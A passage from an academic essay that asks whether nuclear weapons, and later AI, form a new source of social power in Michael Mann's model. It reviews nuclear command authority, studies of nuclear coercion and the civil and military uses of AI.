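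Mann finds it bizarre to associate lethal terror with states and not with armies. He replies that most states rarely kill anyone to enforce their laws, and when they do turn violent, they usually escalate gradually. Police first use riot tactics that injure people but seldom kill them. If these fail, mixed units of police and soldiers may use tear gas and rubber bullets, and the army starts shooting to kill only after that. Mann sees this sequence as a move from political to military power, with a mixture of the two in between. He admits that the most violent states, such as Nazi Germany, go straight from one to the other.

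His other arguments concern armed force that the state doesn't control, such as military coups and guerrillas, whom state armies have rarely defeated since the Second World War. Armies can also conquer new territory, while political power extends only to territory the state already rules.

These are good arguments about armed force in general, but they apply poorly to the bomb. No guerrilla movement or gang has ever had a nuclear weapon, and nobody can conquer and hold a province with one. American planners tried to introduce degrees of nuclear violence from the 1960s on, but no one knows whether a nuclear war would stop at any of them. Mann separated military from political power partly because of the nuclear arms race, but the bomb may fit Poggi's theory better than any other weapon does.

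Mann's best argument in the nuclear case is that soldiers can still act independently of rulers. In August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev isolated him at his holiday house in Crimea and cut his communications, including the equipment he would have needed to authorise a nuclear strike. One of the plotters, the Soviet defence minister, had equipment of the same kind. In Pakistan, General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government in October 1999, less than 18 months after the country's first nuclear tests. The army has kept the leading role in managing the arsenal, including under civilian governments. Even in the United States, President Eisenhower gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him.

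The military and political sides of nuclear power are therefore distinct enough that the military side can escape political control. This is hard to describe in Poggi's terms without reintroducing the distinction under another name. Such cases are rare, however, and governments have worked hard to prevent them. I would call the arsenal a military means under unusually close political control.

### Japan and West Germany

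States under another state's nuclear protection show the difference between the two kinds of power more clearly. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and joined NATO the next year. Japan's constitution renounced war, and from 1967 its government declared that it would not possess, make or admit nuclear weapons, although it had secretly tolerated visits by American ships that carried them. Both countries relied on the United States to deter a Soviet nuclear attack.

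Both states had political power by Mann's definition. Their governments made and enforced laws, ran schools and pension systems, and helped rebuild two of the world's largest economies. West Germany took more than a third of its national income in taxes and social contributions. If a state's political power depended on controlling the most powerful weapons that defended it, both states should have been much weaker at home than they were.

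Poggi could answer that they still had their own police and troops, the kind of force that matters for governing a territory. West Germany's army had nearly half a million soldiers by the 1980s. This is a fair answer, but it requires him to concede that the force a state needs to rule its citizens differs from the force it needs to deter a superpower, which Mann would readily accept.

The separation was never complete. The wartime Allies kept some legal rights over Germany until its unification, and American nuclear bombs were available for West German aircraft to carry in a war. Members of Congress who visited NATO bases in 1960 found such bombs on allied planes, guarded by little more than a single young American sentry, and this discovery was one reason for the coded locks.

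American protection also gave the United States some power over the countries it protected. In the 1960s Washington pressed West Germany to offset the cost of American troops by buying American weapons. In 1967 the president of the German central bank promised in writing not to exchange its dollars for American gold, because the Germans feared that the troops might otherwise leave. The protection consisted of soldiers as well as warheads, so we cannot say how much of this influence came from the warheads. The case shows military power turning into economic power without reducing the West German state's ability to govern at home.

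Heiskala supports Mann's distinction with a remark by Mark Eyskens, the Belgian foreign minister, who in 1991 called Europe an economic giant, a political dwarf and a military worm. The remark supports Mann less than it seems to, because Eyskens thought Europe was weak politically as well as militarily, and a critic could say that one weakness caused the other. Mann's distinction works well for what a state can do inside its borders, but governments with little military power of their own may also have less political influence abroad.

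Shaw drew a more radical conclusion from the same alliances in *Theory of the Global State* (2000). He argued that the Western states had pooled so much of their military power since 1945 that they formed a single conglomerate of state power. The border where they might expect to fight now ran around the whole Western bloc rather than between France and Germany. On this view, West Germany was part of this conglomerate rather than a complete state under someone else's protection, so its case is not evidence that political power survives without military power. But Shaw's view explains NATO's integrated command better than it explains the treatment of nuclear weapons. The American president could consult the allies about using American warheads, but never gave them a general power to order or forbid their use.

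### Malešević's objection

The sociologist Siniša Malešević (2016), in *Nationalism and military power in the twentieth century and beyond*, also objects to Mann's strict separation of political and military power. He thinks that this separation, and Mann's view that nationalism is a direct consequence of war, lead to "explanatory blind alleys" in the study of the past 120 years. He prefers to trace three long-term processes. Organisations become better at coercion as they become more bureaucratic, ideologies that justify them spread through the population, and people's loyalty to small groups of friends and relatives becomes attached to the nation or the army.

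The first of these describes nuclear arsenals well. A missile crew on alert needs little anger or courage, but it depends on an enormous organisation that can maintain the weapon, check the order and make sure that the crew obeys. On Malešević's account, how much that organisation can compel seems to matter more than whether it is called military or political. This avoids assigning one weapon to two sources of power, but someone who wants to know whether Soviet plotters or an elected president could have launched the missiles still has to distinguish the soldiers from the government.

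Malešević's second criticism is that Mann is too optimistic in thinking that military power has weakened around the world. Malešević expects coercive power, nationalism and war to grow as the dominant organisations grow. The nuclear evidence suggests they are partly discussing different things. "Usable" military power, Mann's concern, may have declined because governments dare not use their most destructive weapons, while the capacity for coercion, Malešević's concern, remained immense.

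Mann has since become less optimistic. By 2023 he saw no long-term trend towards more or less war once he included civil wars and other conflicts alongside wars between states and took account of civilian casualties. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell by more than four fifths between 1986 and the early 2020s, but this doesn't show that military power has weakened much, because the United States and Russia each kept more than enough warheads to destroy the other's cities.

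## Did the bomb change the state enough to need its own category?

Several writers have argued that the bomb changed the state itself. They thought it ended the state's ability to protect its people, gave presidents the powers of a monarch, or started an arms race that nobody controlled. If they are right, treating the bomb as only a means of military power may underrate it.

However, something can transform politics without being a source of power. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Labour became scarce, and wages in England rose despite a law Parliament passed in 1351 to hold them down. Serfdom there declined over the following century. Few events have done more to change relations between lords and peasants. The plague did this by changing how much economic power each side had, but nobody held it or used it to make others obey.

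Governments hold the bomb and use it to influence others, so the comparison with plague is limited. But however much changed after 1945, an argument for a new source of power still has to identify people whose power comes from the bomb and not from an office or rank that already existed.

### What officials thought in August 1945

Many of the people who first had the bomb did not see it as a new source of power. In *Endings*, the opening chapter of *Five Days in August* (2007), the historian Michael Gordin shows that before Japan surrendered, many American planners considered the bomb at least partly an "ordinary" weapon. Officers on Tinian, the Pacific island from which the atomic bombers flew, had been sending planes to burn Japanese cities since March 1945. Many of them saw the new bomb as a more efficient firebomb. The comparison was reasonable at the time. The raid on Tokyo on the night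 of 9 March killed perhaps 100,000 people, about as many as the bomb killed at Hiroshima, although the raid took around 300 aircraft.

Almost nobody in Washington expected two bombs to be enough to end the war. Preparations continued after Nagasaki for a third, which would probably have fallen on Tokyo on 19 August, and the teams on Tinian stayed ready until Japan signed the surrender on 2 September. Gordin argues that the bomb got its special status from Japan's sudden decision to surrender on 14 August. American scientists, politicians and journalists credited the bomb because such a dramatic result seemed to need an extraordinary cause.

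Close presidential control also came late. Under an order of 25 July, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop others as they became ready. Truman made no separate decision about Nagasaki. He did not halt atomic attacks until 10 August, when he ordered that any more would need his express permission.

Some people did think the bomb was special from the beginning, particularly those close to the scientists. Stimson, the secretary of war, told his advisory committee in May 1945 not to think of it only as a weapon. The officers on Tinian were judging a handful of bombs that propeller aircraft had to carry to their targets. The hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini in 1954 was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and within a decade missiles could carry hydrogen bombs between continents in half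 an hour. The officers could have been right about 1945 even if the bomb later became something else. Gordin's evidence shows that the bomb began as military power, as part of a bombing campaign already under way, but it doesn't establish what the arsenals had become by the Cuban missile crisis.

### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz thought the bomb had changed the foundations of the state. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, Herz (1957) wrote that the meaning and function of the "sovereign" nation-state had become doubtful. Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains that Herz believed a modern state depended on a "hard shell" of defences that kept other powers out of its territory. Herz found the idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who considered rulers sovereign if they could compel their subjects to obey and could themselves be compelled only by war. A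 ruler behind this shell could put down rebellious lords and enforce the law. Other rulers recognised this authority largely because they could not easily enter the territory.

The shell had started to weaken before 1945. A blockade could starve a country without an invasion, propaganda could turn its people against their government, and bombers could fly over its armies. Herz found that people worried about air attack as early as the eighteenth century. After watching a balloon go up in Paris in 1783, Benjamin Franklin asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard a whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. In Herz's view, nuclear weapons bypassed the shell altogether, leaving the superpowers able to destroy any city in the world but unable to protect their own.

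Eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) withdrew some of his earlier claims and called the 1957 essay somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality". For example, intercontinental missiles had reduced the superpowers' need for bases in other countries. But according to Stirk, he feared that it was almost too late for the territorial state to recover, and expected chaos rather than world government if it failed.

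Events in the following decades support Herz's revised view more than his original one. If people obeyed the state mainly in return for protection, governments should have lost authority when they could no longer provide it. Instead, average public spending in the rich Western countries rose from a little over a quarter of national income in 1960 to more than two fifths in 1980. These states also regulated more of their citizens' lives than ever, even though a Soviet attack could have killed most of those citizens within hours. Perhaps people accepted deterrence as a substitute for defence, or had come to value the state more for its pensions, schools and courts than for protection.

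In Mann's terms, Herz had noticed that military and political power were becoming less closely linked. For centuries, rulers had strengthened their control of a territory by defending it. After the hydrogen bomb, they could no longer defend it in the old sense, but they still controlled it. This greatly changed the relation between two existing sources of power, but it did not give power to any new group.

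### Deudney and anarchy

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney applies a similar argument to the whole system of states, which international relations scholars call anarchic because no government stands above its members. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argued that anarchy is tolerable only as long as distance and geography limit the damage states can quickly do to one another. Missiles removed those limits by making countries on opposite sides of the world as dangerous to each other as close neighbours had once been. In his view, these countries therefore needed some form of common government, as close neighbours had.

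In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (2024) sorts the possible responses to nuclear weapons into three schools. The "repair" school treats the bomb as one more weapon, which states should deploy and perhaps use. The "reform" school relies on deterrence and wants arms control to make it safer. The "revolution" school thinks that the state system has to change and that governments must get rid of nuclear weapons as completely as possible. Many scholars use the phrase "the nuclear revolution" for the adoption of deterrence, but Deudney regards deterrence as a moderate reform because it leaves states in charge.

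The revolutionaries disagree about what should replace anarchy. *Beyond Deterrence* (van Munster and Sylvest, 2013) compares Herz with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted a world government with enough force to keep the peace. Herz thought people first had to develop a sense of their common interest in survival. Others fear that a world state would become a tyranny nobody could escape. Deudney prefers that states bind one another through arms control and shared institutions.

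Defenders of deterrence can answer that states have lived in nuclear anarchy since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, without using one in war. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz even thought that more nuclear states might make the world safer. But the absence of nuclear war since 1949 is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war were one percent every year, the world would still have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding one for those 77 years. Nobody knows the true annual chance, so Deudney may well be right that the present system cannot last.

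Even so, Deudney's conclusion is about the institutions that states need, and it does not show that the bomb has given anyone a new kind of power. He himself reports that revolutionary ideas dominated the debate until about 1960 but were marginal for most of the Cold War. If governments created a world authority to control nuclear weapons, it would hold political power in Mann's sense, but over a much bigger territory.

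### The president's authority to launch

Deudney also argues that nuclear weapons lead to despotism, because a government under attack may have only minutes to respond, which is too little time for debate. In the United States, the best-known case, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, although no law explicitly grants this power. The authority comes from the president's position as commander-in-chief, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the weapons under civilian control, and a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the president.

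A military aide stays close to the president with a briefcase, the "football", which contains the attack options and the means to communicate an order. The president may consult the defence secretary and senior commanders but does not need their consent. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a small card, which proves the president's identity to officers in a military command centre. They send a coded message to the missile, submarine and bomber crews, who compare it with codes they already hold. The land-based missiles can launch within minutes, and nobody can recall them after launch.

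Many people take part in this process, but their job is to check that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. They may refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that if he had doubted an order was legal, he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know exactly.

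In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills traced the modern presidency to the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt spent about two billion dollars on the project while nearly all of Congress knew nothing about it. Wills argued that this secret way of governing became permanent, and that presidents used it for covert operations and undeclared wars as well as for nuclear weapons. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but it last did so in June 1942.

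The literary scholar Elaine Scarry goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy*. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that she thinks Americans must choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. She argues that nuclear weapons take away people's power to stop a war by refusing to fight, as well as their say through Congress. A government that fights with an army needs hundreds of thousands of people to carry its weapons, and they can refuse. In 1917, soldiers in nearly half of France's divisions refused to attack, and their new commander put off any large offensive. A nuclear war needs too few people for the population to block it this way.

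Both arguments describe a real shift in power over other people, but it is less clear that the bomb made it unavoidable. In a *Book Review* of Wills, Perkovich (2010) agreed that the bomb profoundly challenges constitutional government, but thought the end of the Cold War should allow the United States to keep its deterrent and still involve more than the executive in the decision. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren replies in more detail, pointing out that the argument from speed applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe, which is enough time for Congress to vote. A bill introduced in 2016 would have forbidden a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike, but Congress did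 not pass it.

Even retaliation can wait if enough submarines would survive an attack. Much of the president's monopoly therefore comes from strategic choices, and a different strategy would allow a different procedure. Some of the problem would remain, because voters cannot reverse a launch and the people it would kill in other countries never had a vote. Van Buuren still concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy.

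Congress lost control over war partly for reasons other than the bomb. In 1950 Truman sent troops to fight in Korea with conventional weapons and without a declaration of war. Presidents had used force abroad on their own authority long before 1945. The Soviet Union and China did not have democratic consent to war before they had the bomb, so the bomb could not have removed it.

The power to launch nuclear weapons belongs to the office of president, which is the most important fact for classification. At noon on inauguration day, the outgoing president's code stops working and the new president's code becomes valid. Nobody keeps the power after leaving office, however well they understand the weapons. Wills and Scarry make a strong case that the bomb shifted political power from Congress, and from citizens who might refuse to fight, to the president, who already headed the state.

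### Arendt's distinction

The philosopher Hannah Arendt would not have called the ability to launch missiles power. In *On Violence*, written during the Vietnam War, she defined power as people's ability to act together, which a group has only while it stays together. Violence depends on instruments, and with good enough instruments one person can use it against everyone else. Harrington (2016) explains in *Power, violence, and nuclear weapons* that Arendt thought violence could destroy power but never create it.

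Arendt's main example was Vietnam, where the United States had far greater means of violence but could not overcome a well-organised opponent. The Soviet collapse, which she did not live to see, fits her theory even better. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads in 1991, but they were no help once its republics and many of its officials had stopped acting together.

Waltz, by contrast, thought the United States could tolerate losing in Vietnam because the war would not change its position against the Soviet Union. He argued that a state with an unused arsenal is still powerful, just as a rich man who spends little is still rich. Harrington objects that this treats power as a possession and hides the question of what anyone can achieve with it. She does accept that diplomats treat nuclear weapons as a kind of currency in arms control negotiations.

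Arendt's argument depends on her definition of power, which requires people to cooperate. For Mann, deterring an attack is an exercise of power whether or not anyone has cooperated. Arendt's concept is closer to what he calls collective power. Anyone who adopts her definition has a reason to reject the bomb as a fifth source, but would also have to explain why military power is on Mann's list.

She is still right that weapons are useless without people who will act together. Even the president's launch authority depends on such people. In August 1974, shortly before Nixon resigned, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal right to do this. If the commanders had followed his instruction, nuclear weapons would have been of little use to the president. Mann's definition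 of military power already allows for this, because it refers to the *organisation* of violence, not to a stock of weapons.

### Exterminism

In *Notes on Exterminism*, E. P. Thompson traced the momentum of the arms race to the social system that had grown up around the bomb. In his account, this system exists to design, build, operate and justify the weapons system that the bomb is part of. It includes many civilians, has its own chains of command and rules of secrecy, and gets first claim on money and skilled people. Thompson used "exterminism" for the features of a society that push it towards mass extermination, whatever its leaders intend.

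Thompson thought the push for new weapons had different sources in the two blocs. In the United States, arms companies wanted contracts and the armed services competed for new weapons. The Soviet Union had no profit motive, but he compared it to a badly run university with an engineering department so strong that it chooses the vice-chancellor and packs every committee. Each side's new weapons then gave the other side's designers a reason to continue.

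Thompson's best evidence was that weapons often came before the reasons for them. In December 1979 NATO decided to put American cruise missiles in western Europe, and politicians presented this as a reply to the Soviet SS-20 missile. According to Thompson, the cruise missile programme had begun before anyone had heard of the SS-20. In Britain, Edward Heath's government authorised Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris warhead, in 1973, partly to give the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory something to do. It cost about £1 billion, and Parliament did not learn of it until January 1980, under Heath's third successor.

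Of these arguments, Thompson's comes closest to showing a new source of social power. Herz and Deudney describe the bomb's effects on states, and Scarry describes the power it gave presidents. Thompson describes a carrier group, with a network that extends well beyond the army and a pattern of growth that the existing sources may not explain. But he did not conclude that this was a new source. He said he had certainly not discovered a new mode of production, which for a Marxist would have been the most basic kind of category. He compared exterminism to militarism and imperialism, which can appear in very different societies.

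Other Marxists still thought Thompson had claimed too much. The cultural critic Raymond Williams warned against technological determinism and insisted that particular people had chosen these weapons and could choose differently. Davis (1982), in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence*, thought ambitious scientists, rival services and bureaucratic habit were far too small as causes to explain how two entire civilisations had been poisoned. Davis saw the Cold War as a rational conflict between opposed social systems, fought mainly over the Third World, which would have happened even if nobody had invented nuclear weapons. He argued that the United States was building up its arsenal so that it could intervene in poorer countries without Soviet interference.

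Davis explains well why the two sides were enemies, but Thompson better explains why they built so many warheads, since intervention in the Third World did not require tens of thousands of them. Thompson's account matters more for deciding whether the bomb was a new source of social power, because the growth of the arsenals, rather than the hostility between the two sides, might have been independent of other kinds of power.

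Events after 1980 suggest that the bomb did not change the state enough to need its own category. Thompson's most striking example was the MX, a planned American system of 200 missiles moving among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. He expected it to be the greatest single artefact of any civilisation. Although President Reagan wanted more nuclear weapons, he cancelled the shelters in 1981 after strong local opposition, and the air force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy both the cruise missiles in Europe and the SS-20s. Thompson had predicted a collision within two decades, but by the end of that period the Soviet Union no longer existed and both sides had dismantled thousands of warheads.

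Thompson could reply that he wrote the essay to prevent what it predicted. He called for peace movements in both blocs to break the momentum, and those in the West grew much larger. Historians disagree about how much they influenced Reagan and Gorbachev. But if protesters and politicians could stop the arms race, the organisations behind it were less independent than he had feared.

The weapons laboratories did keep some influence. When President Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, he helped win their directors' support by promising the laboratories a large programme to maintain the warheads without testing. But army commanders and heads of ministries routinely make such bargains, and the laboratories depended on Congress to vote the money. To count as the carriers of a new source of social power, Thompson's weapons-makers would have needed enough resources of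 their own to continue the arms race after the superpowers' leaders had decided to end it.

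## How much wider are the uses of AI than those of the bomb?

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attacks, and sometimes to threaten other governments or impress them. Few people dispute that the weapons deter. No government has tried to conquer the whole of a nuclear state, though Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, when Israel already had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

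Prestige is harder to measure. After France's first test, in February 1960, President de Gaulle declared that the country was stronger and prouder than the day before. But prestige depends on what other people think, and India's tests in 1998 led to American sanctions before they earned the country much respect.

Coercion matters more for classification. If a government could use its arsenal to obtain territory, hostages or better terms of trade, the bomb would serve many goals and would do much better on the first of the four tests. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent do something it would rather not do, as distinct from deterrent threats, which are meant to keep it from acting. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, argue that weapons suited to deterrence do not automatically work for compellence.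 Political scientists have tried to settle the question by counting cases.

### Can nuclear weapons make other governments give way?

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, studied 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. Some threats came from more than one state, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, and other challengers 32 percent. When only the challenger had the bomb, it succeeded 16 percent of the time.

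Only ten of the successes belong to nuclear challengers, so these percentages are rough. A simple 95 percent margin of error puts the nuclear success rate between about 9 and 32 percent. Once Sechser and Fuhrmann allow for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers is no longer statistically significant. The data therefore don't show that the bomb makes threats less effective, but they make a large advantage unlikely.

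Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the weapon's limits. A nuclear strike cannot seize a province or rescue a hostage, and it may destroy the thing in dispute. The attacker would also face sanctions, isolation and new enemies, which few demands are worth. In January 1968 North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, captured the American spy ship *Pueblo*. It held the crew for eleven months, until an American general signed a confession that he had just publicly disowned.

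Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a different conclusion with another dataset, International Crisis Behavior, which covers crises whether or not anyone made a threat. He found 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which he split into 52 observations. The side with more warheads won in 54 percent of its observations, and the side with fewer won in 15 percent. In his theory, a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a war, but the side with the larger arsenal expects to suffer somewhat less, so it can let the danger grow for longer before backing down.

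The two sides then criticized each other's data. Kroenig (2013) objected that almost nothing predicts success in the threats dataset, not even conventional military strength, and that some of the results imply that weakness helps. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that shows of force do predict success, and that weak states often have good reasons to resist strong ones. They also noted that Kroenig counts each confrontation twice in his data, as a victory for one side and a defeat for the other.

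Sechser and Fuhrmann's best example is the Berlin crisis of 1961, which Kroenig codes as a Soviet victory. The United States had the larger arsenal, so the case should count against him. But he also compares the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, as if they had no American protection. This gives him four observations that support him, in which the side with more warheads won or the side with fewer lost. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that the effect of superiority disappears once they take alliances into account. A later reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, also found that Kroenig's result did not hold under other reasonable coding and statistical choices.

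Sechser and Fuhrmann make the stronger case in this exchange, but both datasets have a deeper problem, which is that states choose which crises to enter. A government that expects to lose to a nuclear power may give way before anyone makes a threat, and the bomb's easiest successes would then never appear in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this and found little sign of it. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* on their book, however, a reviewer pointed to the earlier choice to build the bomb, which may matter more. Ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build it, so nuclear and non-nuclear challengers may differ in ways that the statistics don't account for.

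A threat by a nuclear state is not always a nuclear threat. The American threat against Serbia in 1998 counts as a failed threat by a nuclear power, though no American official suggested using nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that a state backed with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use. They judged three of them at least plausible successes. These were the threats against Japan in 1945, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. In their view, a threat works best when it surprises the target, as it did Japan, because the target has not already taken the danger into account.

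Ten cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they do show that governments have hardly ever used nuclear weapons to demand something in the more than eighty years they have had them. Even if Kroenig is right, a larger arsenal helps mainly in rare confrontations between nuclear states, so an arsenal still serves very few goals.

### Reactors and hospitals

Nuclear technology has many more uses than the bomb. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors became a large industry, but a much smaller one than Strauss hoped. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, 9 percent of the world's electricity. Their share has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s because other sources grew faster.

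Hospitals use radioactive substances to find tumours and to see how well a heart is working. The IAEA's *Advances in Nuclear Medicine Mean Patient Protection Needs Strengthening* estimates 40 million diagnostic procedures a year.

Existing organisations took over the civil uses of nuclear technology. Utilities run the reactors, hospitals run the scanners, and government agencies license both. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, a larger share than any other country, but its nuclear engineers work for a state-owned power company and do not govern the country. Germany's government closed the country's last reactors in 2023, and the industry could not stop it. In Mann's terms, civil nuclear technology became part of economic power, under political regulation.

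Nuclear power is also fairly easy to separate from the bomb. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The United States has therefore been able to help nearly fifty countries with nuclear energy while trying to keep them from acquiring weapons. The separation has failed at times, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Still, going from a power station to a bomb requires a physical step that inspectors can look for, whereas an AI model that summarises insurance claims can summarise intelligence reports without any such step.

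### AI in the four sources

AI's effect on ideological power is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 76,977 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to use plenty of facts, increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, but also made its statements less accurate.

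A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared models with human experts, including champion debaters and professional political canvassers. The models moved people's views about five points further than the experts did, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But the experts had to type their arguments live, which suits a model better than a canvasser used to talking on doorsteps. Tadepalli also argues that nobody has found persuasion on this scale outside studies, although any campaign could buy the technology.

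*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) suggests why. Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved their opinions by about one percentage point. One openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 21 points. Outside a laboratory, the difficulty is getting people to sit through such a conversation.

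Even 21 points would not amount to ideological power in Mann's sense, which requires a lasting organisation. The medieval Church had persuasive preachers, but it also baptised, married and buried people. A chatbot could help a church or a party recruit. So far, these experiments show that AI is a strong tool for anyone who already has an audience.

AI is already a large business and a common tool. OpenAI reported that its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Inexperienced agents improved most, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse.

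The assistant had learned partly from the best agents' conversations, so the company could use it to pass their methods on to the other agents. Customers got quicker answers, which is a gain in collective power. The company also depended less on its most skilled employees, which gave it more power over them. Factory owners made a similar gain when machines took over skilled work in the nineteenth century. The study tested an early model, much weaker than those now on sale, so its 15 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI can do today.

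The best-documented military use is the Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and pick out possible targets. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that runs much of the programme, said it had more than 20,000 active users. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

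Maven began with software that recognised objects in video, a much narrower kind of AI than today's general models. The Pentagon has since bought general models too, and had a dispute with Anthropic over how that company's models may be used. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, and more than a million people had used it by February 2026. Most of what the chatbots can do there is ordinary office work, such as drafting memos or checking supply lists. Armies need a lot of this work, and nuclear weapons cannot help with it.

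Governments use AI for the same sort of work. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. The government reported in 2025 that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimate. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its part of the trial separately and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Some may have spent it on other tasks that nobody measured.

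Such assistants add to political power only if they help a government regulate its territory, for example by handling more tax returns or benefit claims. AI would then be like literacy and coinage, which have strengthened states but are not exclusive to them, since civil servants and insurance clerks use much the same chatbots.

These results show that people already use AI in all four sources of power, so AI passes the first test, which the bomb fails. They do not show which source AI affects most, because minutes, opinions and numbers of users have no common scale.

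### Horowitz and Kahn on governing AI

Several leaders of AI companies have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that this is a mistake because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon, and its most common uses will be commercial.

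They give two further reasons. The first is that nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so a few governments can restrict access to those materials, but AI depends on no equally scarce material. Advanced chips come closest, and smugglers have moved many of them to China. The second is that the bomb's strategic value is close to all or nothing, since even an old, crude weapon changes how other governments treat its owner. An old, crude AI model doesn't have that effect because its value depends on how well it performs, as with a machine gun or an engine.

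Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies that already set rules for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the International Civil Aviation Organization for aircraft. This makes sense for most uses of AI. A hospital's diagnostic model and an airline's scheduling model can fail in different ways, and doctors and aviation inspectors know more about those failures than a new AI agency would.

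Regulating AI by industry works less well for dangers that come with the model itself. If a general model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists whichever industry bought the model, and no single regulator is responsible. Horowitz and Kahn accept that such risks deserve serious attention but are uncertain how real they are.

Their argument also depends more on AI's lack of an easily controlled raw material than on its range of uses. Nuclear technology has several uses, and the IAEA can monitor it because they all start with the same few materials. If AI depended on something as easy to control as enriched uranium, governments could restrict it however many uses it had. AI's many uses mainly make restricting it more harmful, because a government that kept a model from foreign soldiers would also keep it from foreign hospitals.

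### Ding on how technologies shift power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change which countries are powerful. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses such a technology across its economy than on whether it dominates the most important new industry, which is the usual explanation.

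Ding's clearest case is the second industrial revolution. Before the First World War, Germany dominated the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes largely to machine tools. American firms used them to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles, and American colleges and technical schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Ding also cites Japan, which in the 1980s led the world in several kinds of computer chips and consumer electronics. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but its businesses were slower than American ones to adopt computers.

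If Ding is right, the country with the best AI model may gain less than the one whose firms, schools and ministries learn to use fairly good models well. A general-purpose technology strengthens a state slowly, by making the whole economy more productive. A nuclear arsenal is useful to a government as soon as it is ready, and American nuclear weapons got Stalin's attention without being adopted by thousands of companies.

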